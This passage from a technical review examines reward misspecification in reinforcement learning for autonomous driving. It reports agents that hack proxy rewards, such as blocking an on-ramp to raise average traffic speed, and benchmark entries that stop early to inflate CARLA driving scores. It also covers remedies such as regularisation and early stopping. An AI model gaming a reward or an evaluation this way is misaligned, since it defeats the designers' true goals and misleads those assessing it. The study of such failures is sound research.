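
Such tuning can stop an unwanted behaviour without correcting the reward that caused it. Suppose an agent starts to circle because the reward gives circling a higher return than driving. The designer changes a few weights and retrains, and this time the agent learns to follow the road before it discovers circling. The designer stops there, although circling may still have the higher return. If someone later trains for longer, or uses an algorithm that explores more, the agent may circle again. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually do train for longer once they have settled on a reward. Tuning also biases comparisons between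 algorithms in favour of the one used during tuning.

They accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune shaping that is kept separate from the true reward, since shaping only aids learning. A designer may also correct the reward after watching an agent and realising that the original idea of good driving was incomplete.

In 2021 they knew of no research into the consequences. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox and colleagues, studied them using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

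Even this task can produce behaviour like the circling car's. If being hungry but not thirsty earns at least as much as being fed, the best policy is to stand by the water and drink for ever. Booth and colleagues removed the rewards with this obvious fault and tested the remaining 5,196 with different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. Some rewards that produced high true scores in one setting produced low ones in another. Rankings of the rewards by true score were largely unrelated across settings.

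They then asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Sixty-eight per cent fitted the reward too closely to their own algorithm or settings. More seriously, 53 per cent wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. The experts tended to treat each number as a score for how good a situation was, while the algorithm added the numbers up over time. It is easy to make the same mistake with the speed reward in the opening example, because rewarding speed looks sensible at any single moment and the problem appears only when the rewards are added up.

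The grid is much simpler than driving, so the percentages may not apply to driving rewards. But if over half of the experts misspecified a task with four numbers, designers are unlikely to get a driving reward with ten terms right by inspection. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their latest reward. Researchers are still studying this practice, as in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026).

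### Stating the reward in money

Weights are hard to choose partly because the terms have different units, so a designer must decide, for example, how many metres of progress offset one jolt to a passenger. Knox and colleagues propose measuring everything in money. The reward for a drive would be the change it causes in the expected net profit of everyone affected, including passengers, other road users and the public. Researchers already use rewards measured in money for stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of no case in driving.

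Some of the prices a designer needs already exist. Governments put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death, called the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million in 2020. Multiplying this by the AAA Foundation's fatal crash rates gives a charge per mile. US drivers in their fifties are involved in 1.25 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Assuming one death per crash, the charge is about 15 cents a mile for them and about 44 cents for drivers aged 16 and 17. A designer could compare these sums directly with the costs of fuel and the passengers' time, without tuning any weights.

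Other outcomes are harder to value. Knox and colleagues tried to define three of them, beginning with progress. The natural measure is the fraction of the route completed, which adds up to 1 over a successful trip and gives a circling car no reward, but it can score two very different services equally. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest both average half a route per booking, though most people would much prefer the second. How bad it is to be left halfway depends on information the car rarely has, such as whether the passenger is going to the chemist for urgent medicine or for a snack.

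A designer could value obeying the law at the cost of the penalties for breaking it. Some penalties are fines, but others are hours in court or even time in prison, and none includes what the offence costs the police and the courts. The designer would also need every region's traffic laws in a form that a computer can apply.

Surveying passengers about their experience after each ride would be a nuisance, and people do not always report their feelings accurately. Whether they use the service again may be a better sign, but this is known only long after the drive. Even with prices for everything, a simple sum may be the wrong form for the reward. If success means both arriving and not crashing, no amount of progress should make up for a crash. Knox and colleagues proposed the idea as a research direction and did not build a complete reward from it.

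### The 2024 review

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They found no industry standard for any of these categories that a designer could turn into a reward.

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, so a scrape in a car park is penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Abouelazm and colleagues preferred penalties that depend on speed or on who was hit, combined with a continuous penalty when a collision is only moments away. For progress, they recommended rewarding distance along the route instead of speed, total distance travelled or straight-line distance to the goal. Nine of the publications they reviewed left out comfort. None strictly enforced the speed limit, and the rewards consistently omitted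 economic factors such as fuel.

Abouelazm and colleagues were also concerned that many publications combine the terms by adding them up, which gives no priority to safety. They describe a car that crashes into a stationary obstacle because waiting would lose more points than a collision. The roundabout reward of Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka has this fault. It deducts 1 point per second of waiting and 10 points for a collision, so a car that expects to be stuck for much longer than ten seconds scores higher by hitting whatever is in front of it.

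Abouelazm and colleagues knew of the eight checks and found no other comprehensive method for validating a driving reward. They objected that the checks are hard to carry out by hand, because nobody can go through every situation in complex traffic to see whether the reward encourages something undesirable. They called for an automatic framework and suggested starting with programs that already generate dangerous traffic scenes for testing cars.

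The objection is strong for loopholes, which can depend on an unusual arrangement of vehicles. It is much weaker for comparing crashing with parking and for calculating the indifference point. These two checks take a few lines of arithmetic and were enough to find serious faults in all nine rewards, though the faults in the rally game's reward are excusable.

### Automating the checks, and newer rewards

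Part of the automation existed before the review. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that searches for driving situations likely to expose a fault in a reward and shows them to the designer, who revises the reward. In tests from six starting points, this led to better rewards than picking situations at random or picking those that looked difficult. One of the most useful situations was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward led the car to crash. A person checking by hand could easily have passed over this scene as too simple. The tests used a simulated designer that already had the correct reward, so they do not show how well a real designer would use the program's suggestions.

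*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the comparison of preferences beyond a single pair, using a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of different sets of behaviour agrees with a person's. The score partly supplies the measure that Knox and colleagues looked for and did not find, though it is meant for reinforcement learning in general. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the approach from tuning rewards to learning them. The score can mislead if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe. In driving, moreover, few people can tell by eye whether a car crashes every 100,000 kilometres or every 500,000, so the indifference point remains useful there.

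Newer rewards often still fail the shaping check. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists rewards for pointing along the lane and for smooth steering among those in common use. The 2026 reward from *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* penalises straying from the centre of the lane, as rewards did in 2018. The review also lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision. Because a parked car collects this bonus, adding it makes a reward more likely to rank parking above a crash, but also gives the agent a reason to stay parked or take longer to finish. Whether a new reward passes the crash-risk check depends on its weights, time step and termination rules, which nine of the ten audited publications did not give in full.

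## Experiments on optimising traffic speed as a proxy, 2022 to 2026

An audit can show that a reward ranks a bad drive above a good one, but not whether a trained agent will learn to drive that way. To test that, researchers train an agent on a proxy reward and separately measure the outcome they want. Simulated traffic suits this because the simulator can time every journey while the agent earns reward for something else.

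In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine pairs of a true reward and a flawed proxy in simulations of road traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and a video game. In the traffic simulations, the agent sets the acceleration of a few automated cars. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving in which each car goes as fast as it can while keeping a gap to the one ahead.

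Some of the proxies gave one outcome the wrong weight, such as too small a penalty for hard acceleration. Others covered only part of the area that mattered. In the case closest to the circling car, the true reward was for a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a different quantity that seems equivalent, the average velocity of all the cars.

### The blocked on-ramp

When cars merge onto a motorway from an on-ramp, the cars behind them have to slow down. The agents that did best on the proxy avoided this by stopping an automated car on the ramp. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) repeated the experiment and report in *Correlated Proxies* that the car stays there indefinitely and blocks the cars behind it, so nobody merges and the motorway traffic keeps its speed.

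Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and 4 are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 24 average 15 metres per second. If the first ramp car stops for good and blocks the other three, the motorway cars travel at 25 and the ramp cars at 0, for an average of 20.8. The proxy, average speed, is then more than a third higher, but the average commute time grows without limit because the four ramp cars never arrive.

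More generally, let v_m be the average speed when cars merge, v_f the speed of the motorway when they don't, and s the share of cars standing still. Blocking the ramp raises the proxy whenever:

(1 − s) × v_f > v_m

The worse the congestion that merging causes, the more cars the agent can strand and still come out ahead.

Here the agent is rewarded for the speed of all the cars, so it can gain far more reward from the others than it loses by parking one. A car rewarded only for its own speed would gain nothing by parking. The behaviour resembles circling because speed measures the distance cars cover, not whether they reach their destinations.

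### More capable agents and sudden changes

Pan and colleagues varied the agent's capability by changing the size of its neural network, the length of its training, how finely it could choose its actions, and how much noise its observations contained. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Agents with smaller networks let the automated car merge from the ramp, which slowed motorway traffic somewhat, while those with larger networks kept it on the ramp.

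Comparing the returns places the fault in the reward, because the larger networks found a policy that scores higher on the proxy. A designer who saw the smaller network drive tolerably and gave it more capacity would have made the commutes worse. Still, hacking occurred in only five of the nine pairs, so a flawed proxy did not always do harm.

In some cases the true reward fell sharply when agents reached a certain level of capability and their behaviour changed in kind. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. The ramp example may show why they happen. A car can either merge or block the ramp, and there is probably little to gain in between, since a car that hesitates at the end of the ramp holds up its own queue and still disturbs the motorway when it finally merges. An agent's improvement at merging therefore gives little warning that a slightly more capable agent will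 stop merging altogether.

This makes it risky to test a reward on a small network and assume that a larger one will do more of the same. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task, in which a detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one and must classify whether the unknown one is misbehaving. Their baseline detectors compared how likely the two policies were to take each action, and none did best in every case.

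Comparing policies action by action can miss large differences in their outcomes, as Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate with the insulin simulation. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step looks almost the same, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a car that brakes a little more than usual at every step will eventually stop. A detector that compares actions also has to avoid flagging policies that are unusual because they are better.

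### An earlier warning from the same simulator

Traffic researchers already knew about the problem with average speed. *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021) used Flow, the same traffic software as Pan and colleagues. Earlier work with Flow had judged policies by average speed, including on closed loops with a fixed set of cars. Average speed is a sound measure on such a loop because the number of cars passing a point each hour equals their average speed times the number of cars per kilometre, which cannot change.

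Cui and colleagues simulated an open road, a 700-metre motorway with a ramp joining 600 metres along, and set the simulator to send in 2,200 cars an hour. One in ten cars on the main road was automated, and a central policy controlled up to five of them at once. For each reward, they trained three policies, kept the one with the highest return and tested it in 100 simulations.

| Reward | Average speed | Cars entering per hour | Cars leaving per hour |
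|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 7.3 m/s | 1,725 | 1,558 |
| Closeness to a target speed, with a penalty for small gaps | 19.0 m/s | 1,769 | 1,725 |
| Average speed | 19.3 m/s | 1,408 | 1,379 |
| Cars leaving the road | 16.2 m/s | 1,865 | 1,804 |

The agent rewarded for average speed achieved the highest average speed, so it had learned its task, but it let fewer cars through than human drivers did. One way to raise the average is to slow down just after entering, which keeps other cars out until the road ahead has cleared. Cars that can't get in have no speed in the simulator, so the average leaves them out, even though a commuter would count the wait as part of the journey. Nearly 800 of the 2,200 cars requested each hour never entered.

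Cui and colleagues proposed rewarding the number of cars that leave. Holding cars back eventually reduces this reward, because cars can't leave if they haven't entered. The agent trained this way was 16 per cent slower on average than the speed-rewarded agent but got 31 per cent more cars through.

Average speed can mislead as a test score even when nobody trains on it. On a much longer simulated road, modelled on Interstate 696 in Michigan, one agent was rightly rewarded for the number of cars that got through, but it failed to learn and let through only 367 an hour, compared with 937 for human drivers. Its average speed of 19.6 metres per second was still the highest of any policy tried on that road, so a comparison on speed alone would have ranked it first.

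In one version of the experiment, each automated car learned from its own reward, which was based on the average speed of all traffic for as long as that car remained on the road. The network's average speed fell to 1.5 metres per second, and a recording shows an automated car stopping so that merging traffic could go by at full speed. Cui and colleagues explain that training had become stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

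The reward was also partly responsible. Without discounting, a car that travels the 700 metres at the same speed as everyone else collects 700 points however fast it goes. At 7 metres per second it collects 7 points a second for 100 seconds, and at 14 it collects 14 points a second for 50 seconds. A car that stayed for the whole 1,000-second simulation would collect about 1,500 points, even with traffic averaging only 1.5 metres per second. When Cui and colleagues added a bonus of 20 for leaving the road, the number of cars getting through rose from 271 an hour to 1,745.

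### Almost every proxy is hackable

The ramp and the open road are particular cases. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked how often a proxy can be entirely safe to optimise. Write J₁(π) for the average return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its average return under another. Their condition for hackability, that the two reward functions disagree about the order of some policies π and π′, then reads:

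J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the two reward functions are unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy can ever reduce the true reward.

Their main result covers all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. Over that set, two reward functions are unhackable only in trivial cases: either one of them gives every policy the same return, or both rank all policies in the same order.

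| Policy | Average speed | Chance of arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 m/s | 0% |
| Drive slowly | 5 m/s | 90% |
| Drive briskly | 10 m/s | 95% |

These three policies rank in the same order by speed and by arrival, so speed would be an unhackable proxy for arrival if no other policies were available. But a car could also choose at random each morning, driving briskly on 60 per cent of days and staying parked on the rest. It would average 6 metres per second and arrive 57 per cent of the time. This policy ranks above driving slowly by speed but far below it by arrival.

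Some mixture of parking and brisk driving will cause this conflict whenever slow driving sits at different points between the two on the speed and arrival scales. Here it sits halfway up the speed scale and about 95 per cent of the way up the arrival scale. If the two positions matched for every policy, speed and arrival would rank all policies the same way, and optimising speed would be as good as optimising arrival. Skalse and colleagues use nearly this argument for policies that can remember a choice made at the start. They then extend the result to policies that respond only to the current state, using the fact that a return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state.

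The theorem has limited implications for a real car, because a hackable proxy can be harmless. An agent that maximised speed over these policies would drive briskly every day, which is also the best policy for arriving. If there were a fourth policy that circled a car park at 12 metres per second and never arrived, maximising speed would become useless, but the proxy would be classed as hackable in both cases. Progress along the route is also hackable unless it ranks every possible policy exactly as the designer would. Designers therefore can't use the definition to choose between two imperfect rewards.

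Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. The definition counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true score as a problem, though training on the proxy is unlikely to find one. The theorem still holds if one considers only policies close to the best. Some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies, but a neural network with adjustable weights is not limited to such a list.

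Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimise a proxy must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. Wayve's safety driver limited the policies by ending any episode in which the car permanently left its lane.

### Staying close to ordinary driving

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the policies close to a base policy, which is the reference policy in their definition of a hackable proxy. They write r for the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits.

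They tested the definition on the ramp, using a base policy trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model. Average speed and commute time were clearly correlated under that policy, but the correlation broke down once an agent optimised speed. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so normal traffic contained almost no evidence about what happens when one does.

The remedy is regularisation, which here means subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance by comparing how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. If μ is that frequency for the new policy and μ_b for the base policy, the distance is:

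χ² = (sum of μ²/μ_b over all states and actions) − 1

They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy. With both improvements measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Suppose r is 0.8 and traffic is divided into two situations, a car stopped on the ramp and everything else. If ramp stops rise from 10 to 20 per cent of the time, χ² is about 0.11, and any proxy improvement above 0.2 standard deviations guarantees a true improvement. If they rise from 0.1 to 50 per cent, χ² is about 249, and the proxy would have to improve by 9.5 standard deviations to guarantee one. The correlation in normal traffic is therefore little assurance about a policy that spends half its time in a situation that rarely occurs in normal traffic, although the bound does not prove that such a policy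 is bad.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands. Numbers closer to zero mean shorter commutes.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving (the base policy) | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Trained on average speed, penalty for unusual states and actions | −1.15 |
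| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the agent did about 25 times as badly as the imitation of human driving. With the best penalty, training on the same proxy achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement over human driving that training on the true reward did. Average speed was therefore a useful proxy for commutes as long as the agent did not stray too far from ordinary driving.

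The size of the failure needs some care, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training so that hacking would occur without a penalty. They also report each method at its best penalty strength, judged by true reward, which a designer who lacks the true reward couldn't do. Their results at other strengths are therefore more informative about practice. These are for the penalty on unusual states and actions:

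| Penalty strength | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 |

Between the first two rows, the outcome switches from a blocked ramp to better-than-human traffic. The runs at 0.00002 varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 30, so some evidently still blocked the ramp. The switch looks like a phase transition of the kind Pan and colleagues found, except that here the constraint changes instead of the agent's capability. The results also suggest that too strong a penalty is safer than too weak a one. Agents trained with five times the best penalty strength still beat human driving, while those trained with a quarter of it failed badly.

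Penalising only unusual actions worked nearly as well on the ramp, but did not meaningfully improve on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin simulations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this type of penalty cannot guarantee an improvement in general, for the same reason that comparing actions is a weak way to detect hacking. Developers of language models commonly use such a penalty.

Regularisation should help against a car that spins in a car park, since ordinary drivers spend almost no time with the steering wheel turned all the way. It might help less against a car that keeps circling the block. Each street and left turn is normal, so if the state includes only the camera image, the car never enters an unusual state. Regularisation also discourages good policies that no human driver would think of.

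### Stopping before the true reward falls

The other approach is to limit the amount of optimisation. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) made this testable in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a random policy and optimise the proxy harder and harder. They count the law as holding in a given case if the true reward rises to a peak and then falls, and they measure the severity by the size of the fall.

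They tried this in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards and proxies at various distances from them. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The worlds were small enough for a standard algorithm to solve almost exactly, so failed learning can't explain the falls. The percentage is a poor guide to how often this happens in driving, where people choose their proxies for a reason.

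They explain this geometrically, treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. All the possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Optimising the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, both rewards increase at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can go no further in that direction, so it moves along the face instead, which may reduce the true reward.

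An agent can plausibly raise average traffic speed at first by smoothing out sudden braking, which also shortens commutes. Once it has smoothed out as much braking as it can, the remaining way to raise the average would be to keep cars off the motorway.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. The designer estimates θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward, then stops training when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in the policy's behaviour drops below a threshold proportional to sin θ. The rule needs only the proxy, so the designer doesn't have to wait for the true reward to start falling, which would be too late after a phase transition. The rule prevented this fall in every experiment.

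Stopping early also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. This is because the rule is designed for the worst possible true reward, and the actual one is usually better. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates θ. A driving team would have to estimate θ and the frequencies of an enormous number of states, so the result is more useful as an explanation than as a procedure. Agents that gave less weight to future reward had smaller falls in true reward, which fits the earlier arithmetic on circling, where a higher γ made circling harder to beat.

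### Follow-ups since 2025

Later theoretical work examines when the fall should happen. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal, particularly its tail, or how common extreme values are. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the pattern, pushing the proxy higher keeps helping if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme discrepancies. As extreme discrepancies become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dropping the usual assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent does not change the type of effect when extremes of both are rare.

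Commute time has a lower limit because even an empty road takes time to drive, but a blocked ramp can make the discrepancy enormous. Average speed on that road therefore seems to be a harmful proxy, though this is an analogy rather than a measurement of the tails.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designer has specified the proxy in astronomical detail. It also proves that for any amount of detail there is some proxy with which a suitably limited agent can improve on the present state of affairs, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law. The smaller networks on the ramp are a modest example of such agents. The theorem doesn't specify how limited a traffic agent needs to be, and the phase transitions suggest that a designer would have trouble finding out by gradually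 raising its capability.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) returns to the traffic simulation and builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with average speed, and the method trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Policies trained this way had the highest expected worst-case returns, while averaging over several candidate rewards did not give enough protection. The method also shows which features the worst-case reward weights most heavily, so a designer can revise the proxy where it is most open to exploitation.

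*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method that changes the proxy instead of restraining the agent. The method trains an agent on the proxy, then shows a person pairs of drives, one by that agent and one by a safe reference policy, and the person picks the better drive. It uses these choices to learn a correction, which it adds to the proxy. Where the proxy ranks a pair as the person does, the method is designed to leave the proxy unchanged. Where the rankings differ, it favours lowering the rejected drive's score over raising the other's, on the assumption that most hacking comes from rewards that are too high. It then retrains the agent on the corrected proxy and repeats the process.

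On the benchmarks from Pan and colleagues, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, and the reference policy did not have to be especially good. The comparisons came from a simulated judge that used the true reward, with some random errors. A real judge would also have to see the ramp, because a recording of the motorway alone would make traffic look better when the ramp was blocked.

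## Driving scores as proxies, in benchmarks and on the road

The traffic researchers could check their agents against commute times. Most people who build driving policies for ordinary roads judge them by a benchmark score. This score is also a proxy for good driving, and Knox and colleagues meant their checks on rewards to apply to performance measures too. A flawed score does limited harm when people use it only to rank finished policies, but it can do much more once someone trains a policy on the score or adjusts a policy by hand to raise it.

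### Distance from a recorded drive

The easiest test to run is open-loop evaluation. The policy receives the sensor readings from one moment of a person's recorded drive and predicts the car's path over the next few seconds. The evaluator then compares that path with the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives the car in a simulator, so an early mistake affects what follows.

The usual open-loop measure is the L2 error, the distance in metres between the predicted position and the recorded one at the same instant, averaged over several instants. Suppose the recorded driver passes a parked van with half a metre to spare. A plan that follows the same line one metre behind has an L2 error of 1 metre, the same as a plan that runs one metre closer to the van and hits it.

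Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested how much a policy needs to see to do well on this measure. nuScenes is a set of about 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. They gave a small neural network no camera images, only 21 numbers representing the car's recent positions, velocity and acceleration and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average L2 error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two well-known systems that use cameras. It collided in 0.19 per cent of cases, compared with 0.14 for VAD, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819.

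The command helped because it gave the network a hint about the path it had to predict. It was "left" if the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left over the next three seconds. VAD and UniAD received such commands too.

The data explains most of this. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that 73.9 per cent of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. A rule that holds the current speed and direction has an average error of 0.83 metres, which is better than UniAD's published figure. When they gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planning scores barely changed. They also measured how often a plan crossed the edge of the road, which showed a difference that the L2 error had hidden. A network that knew only the car's own motion and the command crossed it in 2.93 per cent of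 cases, compared with 1.59 per cent for a version of UniAD that had the same information plus cameras.

Closed-loop driving exposes the weakness more clearly. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) collects results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where Zhai and colleagues' network has a success rate of zero. Zhai and colleagues had already called the network an impractical toy.

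The two kinds of test can rank policies in opposite orders. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, traffic reacts | Closed-loop, traffic replays the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
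| PDM-Open, a simple learned planner | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| The same model with a tenth of the acceleration | 48 | 54 | 66 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 options and picks the best | 42 | 92 | 93 |

The third row is a small example of optimising a proxy. Reducing one setting brought the planner's predictions closer to the human recordings but made its driving worse.

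Dauner and colleagues show how this happens in a single scene. The rule-based planner chose a different lane from the human driver but stayed safely on the road, so it scored badly in open loop and well in closed loop. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but when it drove, its small errors accumulated and it veered off the road. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan benchmark's paper, cautions that the reacting traffic also follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which may favour a planner that makes the same assumptions. That can't be the main reason for the rule-based planner's high closed-loop score, because it scored almost the same when the traffic replayed its recorded movements.

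In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the L2 error with closed-loop scores for seven newer systems and found no significant relationship. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in their table give −0.14. A good predictor would have a correlation close to −1.

### CARLA's driving score and early stopping

CARLA's public leaderboard tests policies in closed loop on long routes, so a policy can't do well by predicting what a human did. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the score for a route is:

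driving score = R × P, where P = p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …

R is the percentage of the route completed. Each n is the number of infractions of one type, and each p is the penalty factor for that type: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign.

Each infraction therefore reduces the whole score, including points already earned for distance. Suppose a car on a 10-kilometre route hits another vehicle once per kilometre. The last column uses a later formula.

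| Car stops after | Collisions | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 2 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 3 km | 3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 5 km | 5 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under version 2.0, the car scores twelve times as much by stopping after two kilometres as by finishing. If infractions multiply the score by an average factor I per kilometre, the car maximises its score by stopping after 1/ln(1/I) kilometres, regardless of the route's length. A better driver should stop later, and should finish only if the route is shorter than this distance.

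Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their own policy, which gives a stopping point of 1.18 kilometres. They set the car to halt after 1.5 kilometres to allow for error. Stopping early raised the policy's score from 0.96 to 5.10, even though it cut average route completion from 68.5 to 11.5 per cent.

The winner of the camera-and-sensor track in the 2024 CARLA challenge also had its car stop after a set distance. *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports official scores of 3.93 when the car stopped after 1,300 metres, 6.87 after 2,100 and 6.35 after 2,400. The last two are too close to separate, since repeated runs with the same settings differed by up to 1.5 points. The car stopped only once its steering was nearly straight, to avoid halting in the middle of a junction and being hit.

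Researchers, rather than a learning algorithm, found this trick. They worked it out with algebra and programmed it in, and both teams said so openly. The failure is the same as that of the boat in the lagoon, except that people did the optimising. Zimmerlin and colleagues also infer that every good entry stopped early, deliberately or otherwise, because none completed more than about 18 per cent of its routes. That is less certain, as a car may also fail to finish because it gets stuck.

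CARLA acknowledged the problem and changed the formula in March 2025. The penalty in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* is:

P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

Here c is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. At a steady rate of infractions, the score now always rises with distance, as the table shows. But it rises slowly, and a car can still score higher by stopping just before an unusually hard stretch. If the last kilometre of the example had two collisions instead of one, the car would score 11.5 by finishing and 12.3 by stopping at nine kilometres.

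Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, which multiplies route completion by the penalty per kilometre. The example car would then score 12 after two kilometres and 60 at the end. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) adopted this version for long routes.

Bench2Drive's routes are only about 150 metres long, so early stopping matters less there, but its comfort score has a similar fault. The score is the share of one-second pieces of a drive in which the car moves gently, and a stationary car passes every time. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that across eight models the score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still. The correlation fell to 0.06 when comfort was measured per metre driven.

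They also found that the benchmark's software often steered for the model. On a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score was 53.4, and a program that ignored its sensors and drove along the route at a constant 5 metres per second scored 48.6. When they stopped the software from overriding the model's steering, UniAD's score dropped to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. The two models had looked about equally good on the default scores.

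### NAVSIM's score

NAVSIM lies between the two kinds of test. As *FlowR2A* (2026) describes it, the policy sees a real recorded scene and returns a four-second plan of eight positions, half a second apart. A simulator then moves a model of the car along the plan. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

Wang and colleagues set out how the benchmark scores the result. The PDM score, or PDMS, is:

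PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC falls to zero if the car causes a collision, and DAC falls to zero if it leaves the drivable area. Either one makes the whole score zero. TTC (time to collision) measures whether the car keeps clear of an imminent crash, EP (ego progress) measures how far it gets along the route, and C measures comfort. Papers usually multiply the total by 100. A safe, comfortable plan with 80 per cent of the possible progress scores 92. A plan to stand still scores 58 if nothing else goes wrong, which is high for a plan that makes no progress but far below what current models achieve.

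The extended version, EPDMS, can also reduce the score to zero for driving in the wrong direction or running a red light. It adds lane keeping and stricter comfort terms to the average, including extended comfort, which checks whether consecutive plans are consistent. It also omits a penalty where the human driver broke the same rule.

PDMS predicts closed-loop driving much better than L2 error does. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and Bench2Drive's driving score across eight systems. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress term alone and only 0.45 for the collision term, perhaps because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions.

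The largest exception was SafeDrive, which ranked third by PDMS but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which they say NAVSIM tolerates but closed-loop tests penalize as slow driving. This explanation looks doubtful because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the systems that overtook it in closed loop, and Wang and colleagues say the version of the driving score they used omits slow-driving penalties.

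### Training on the score

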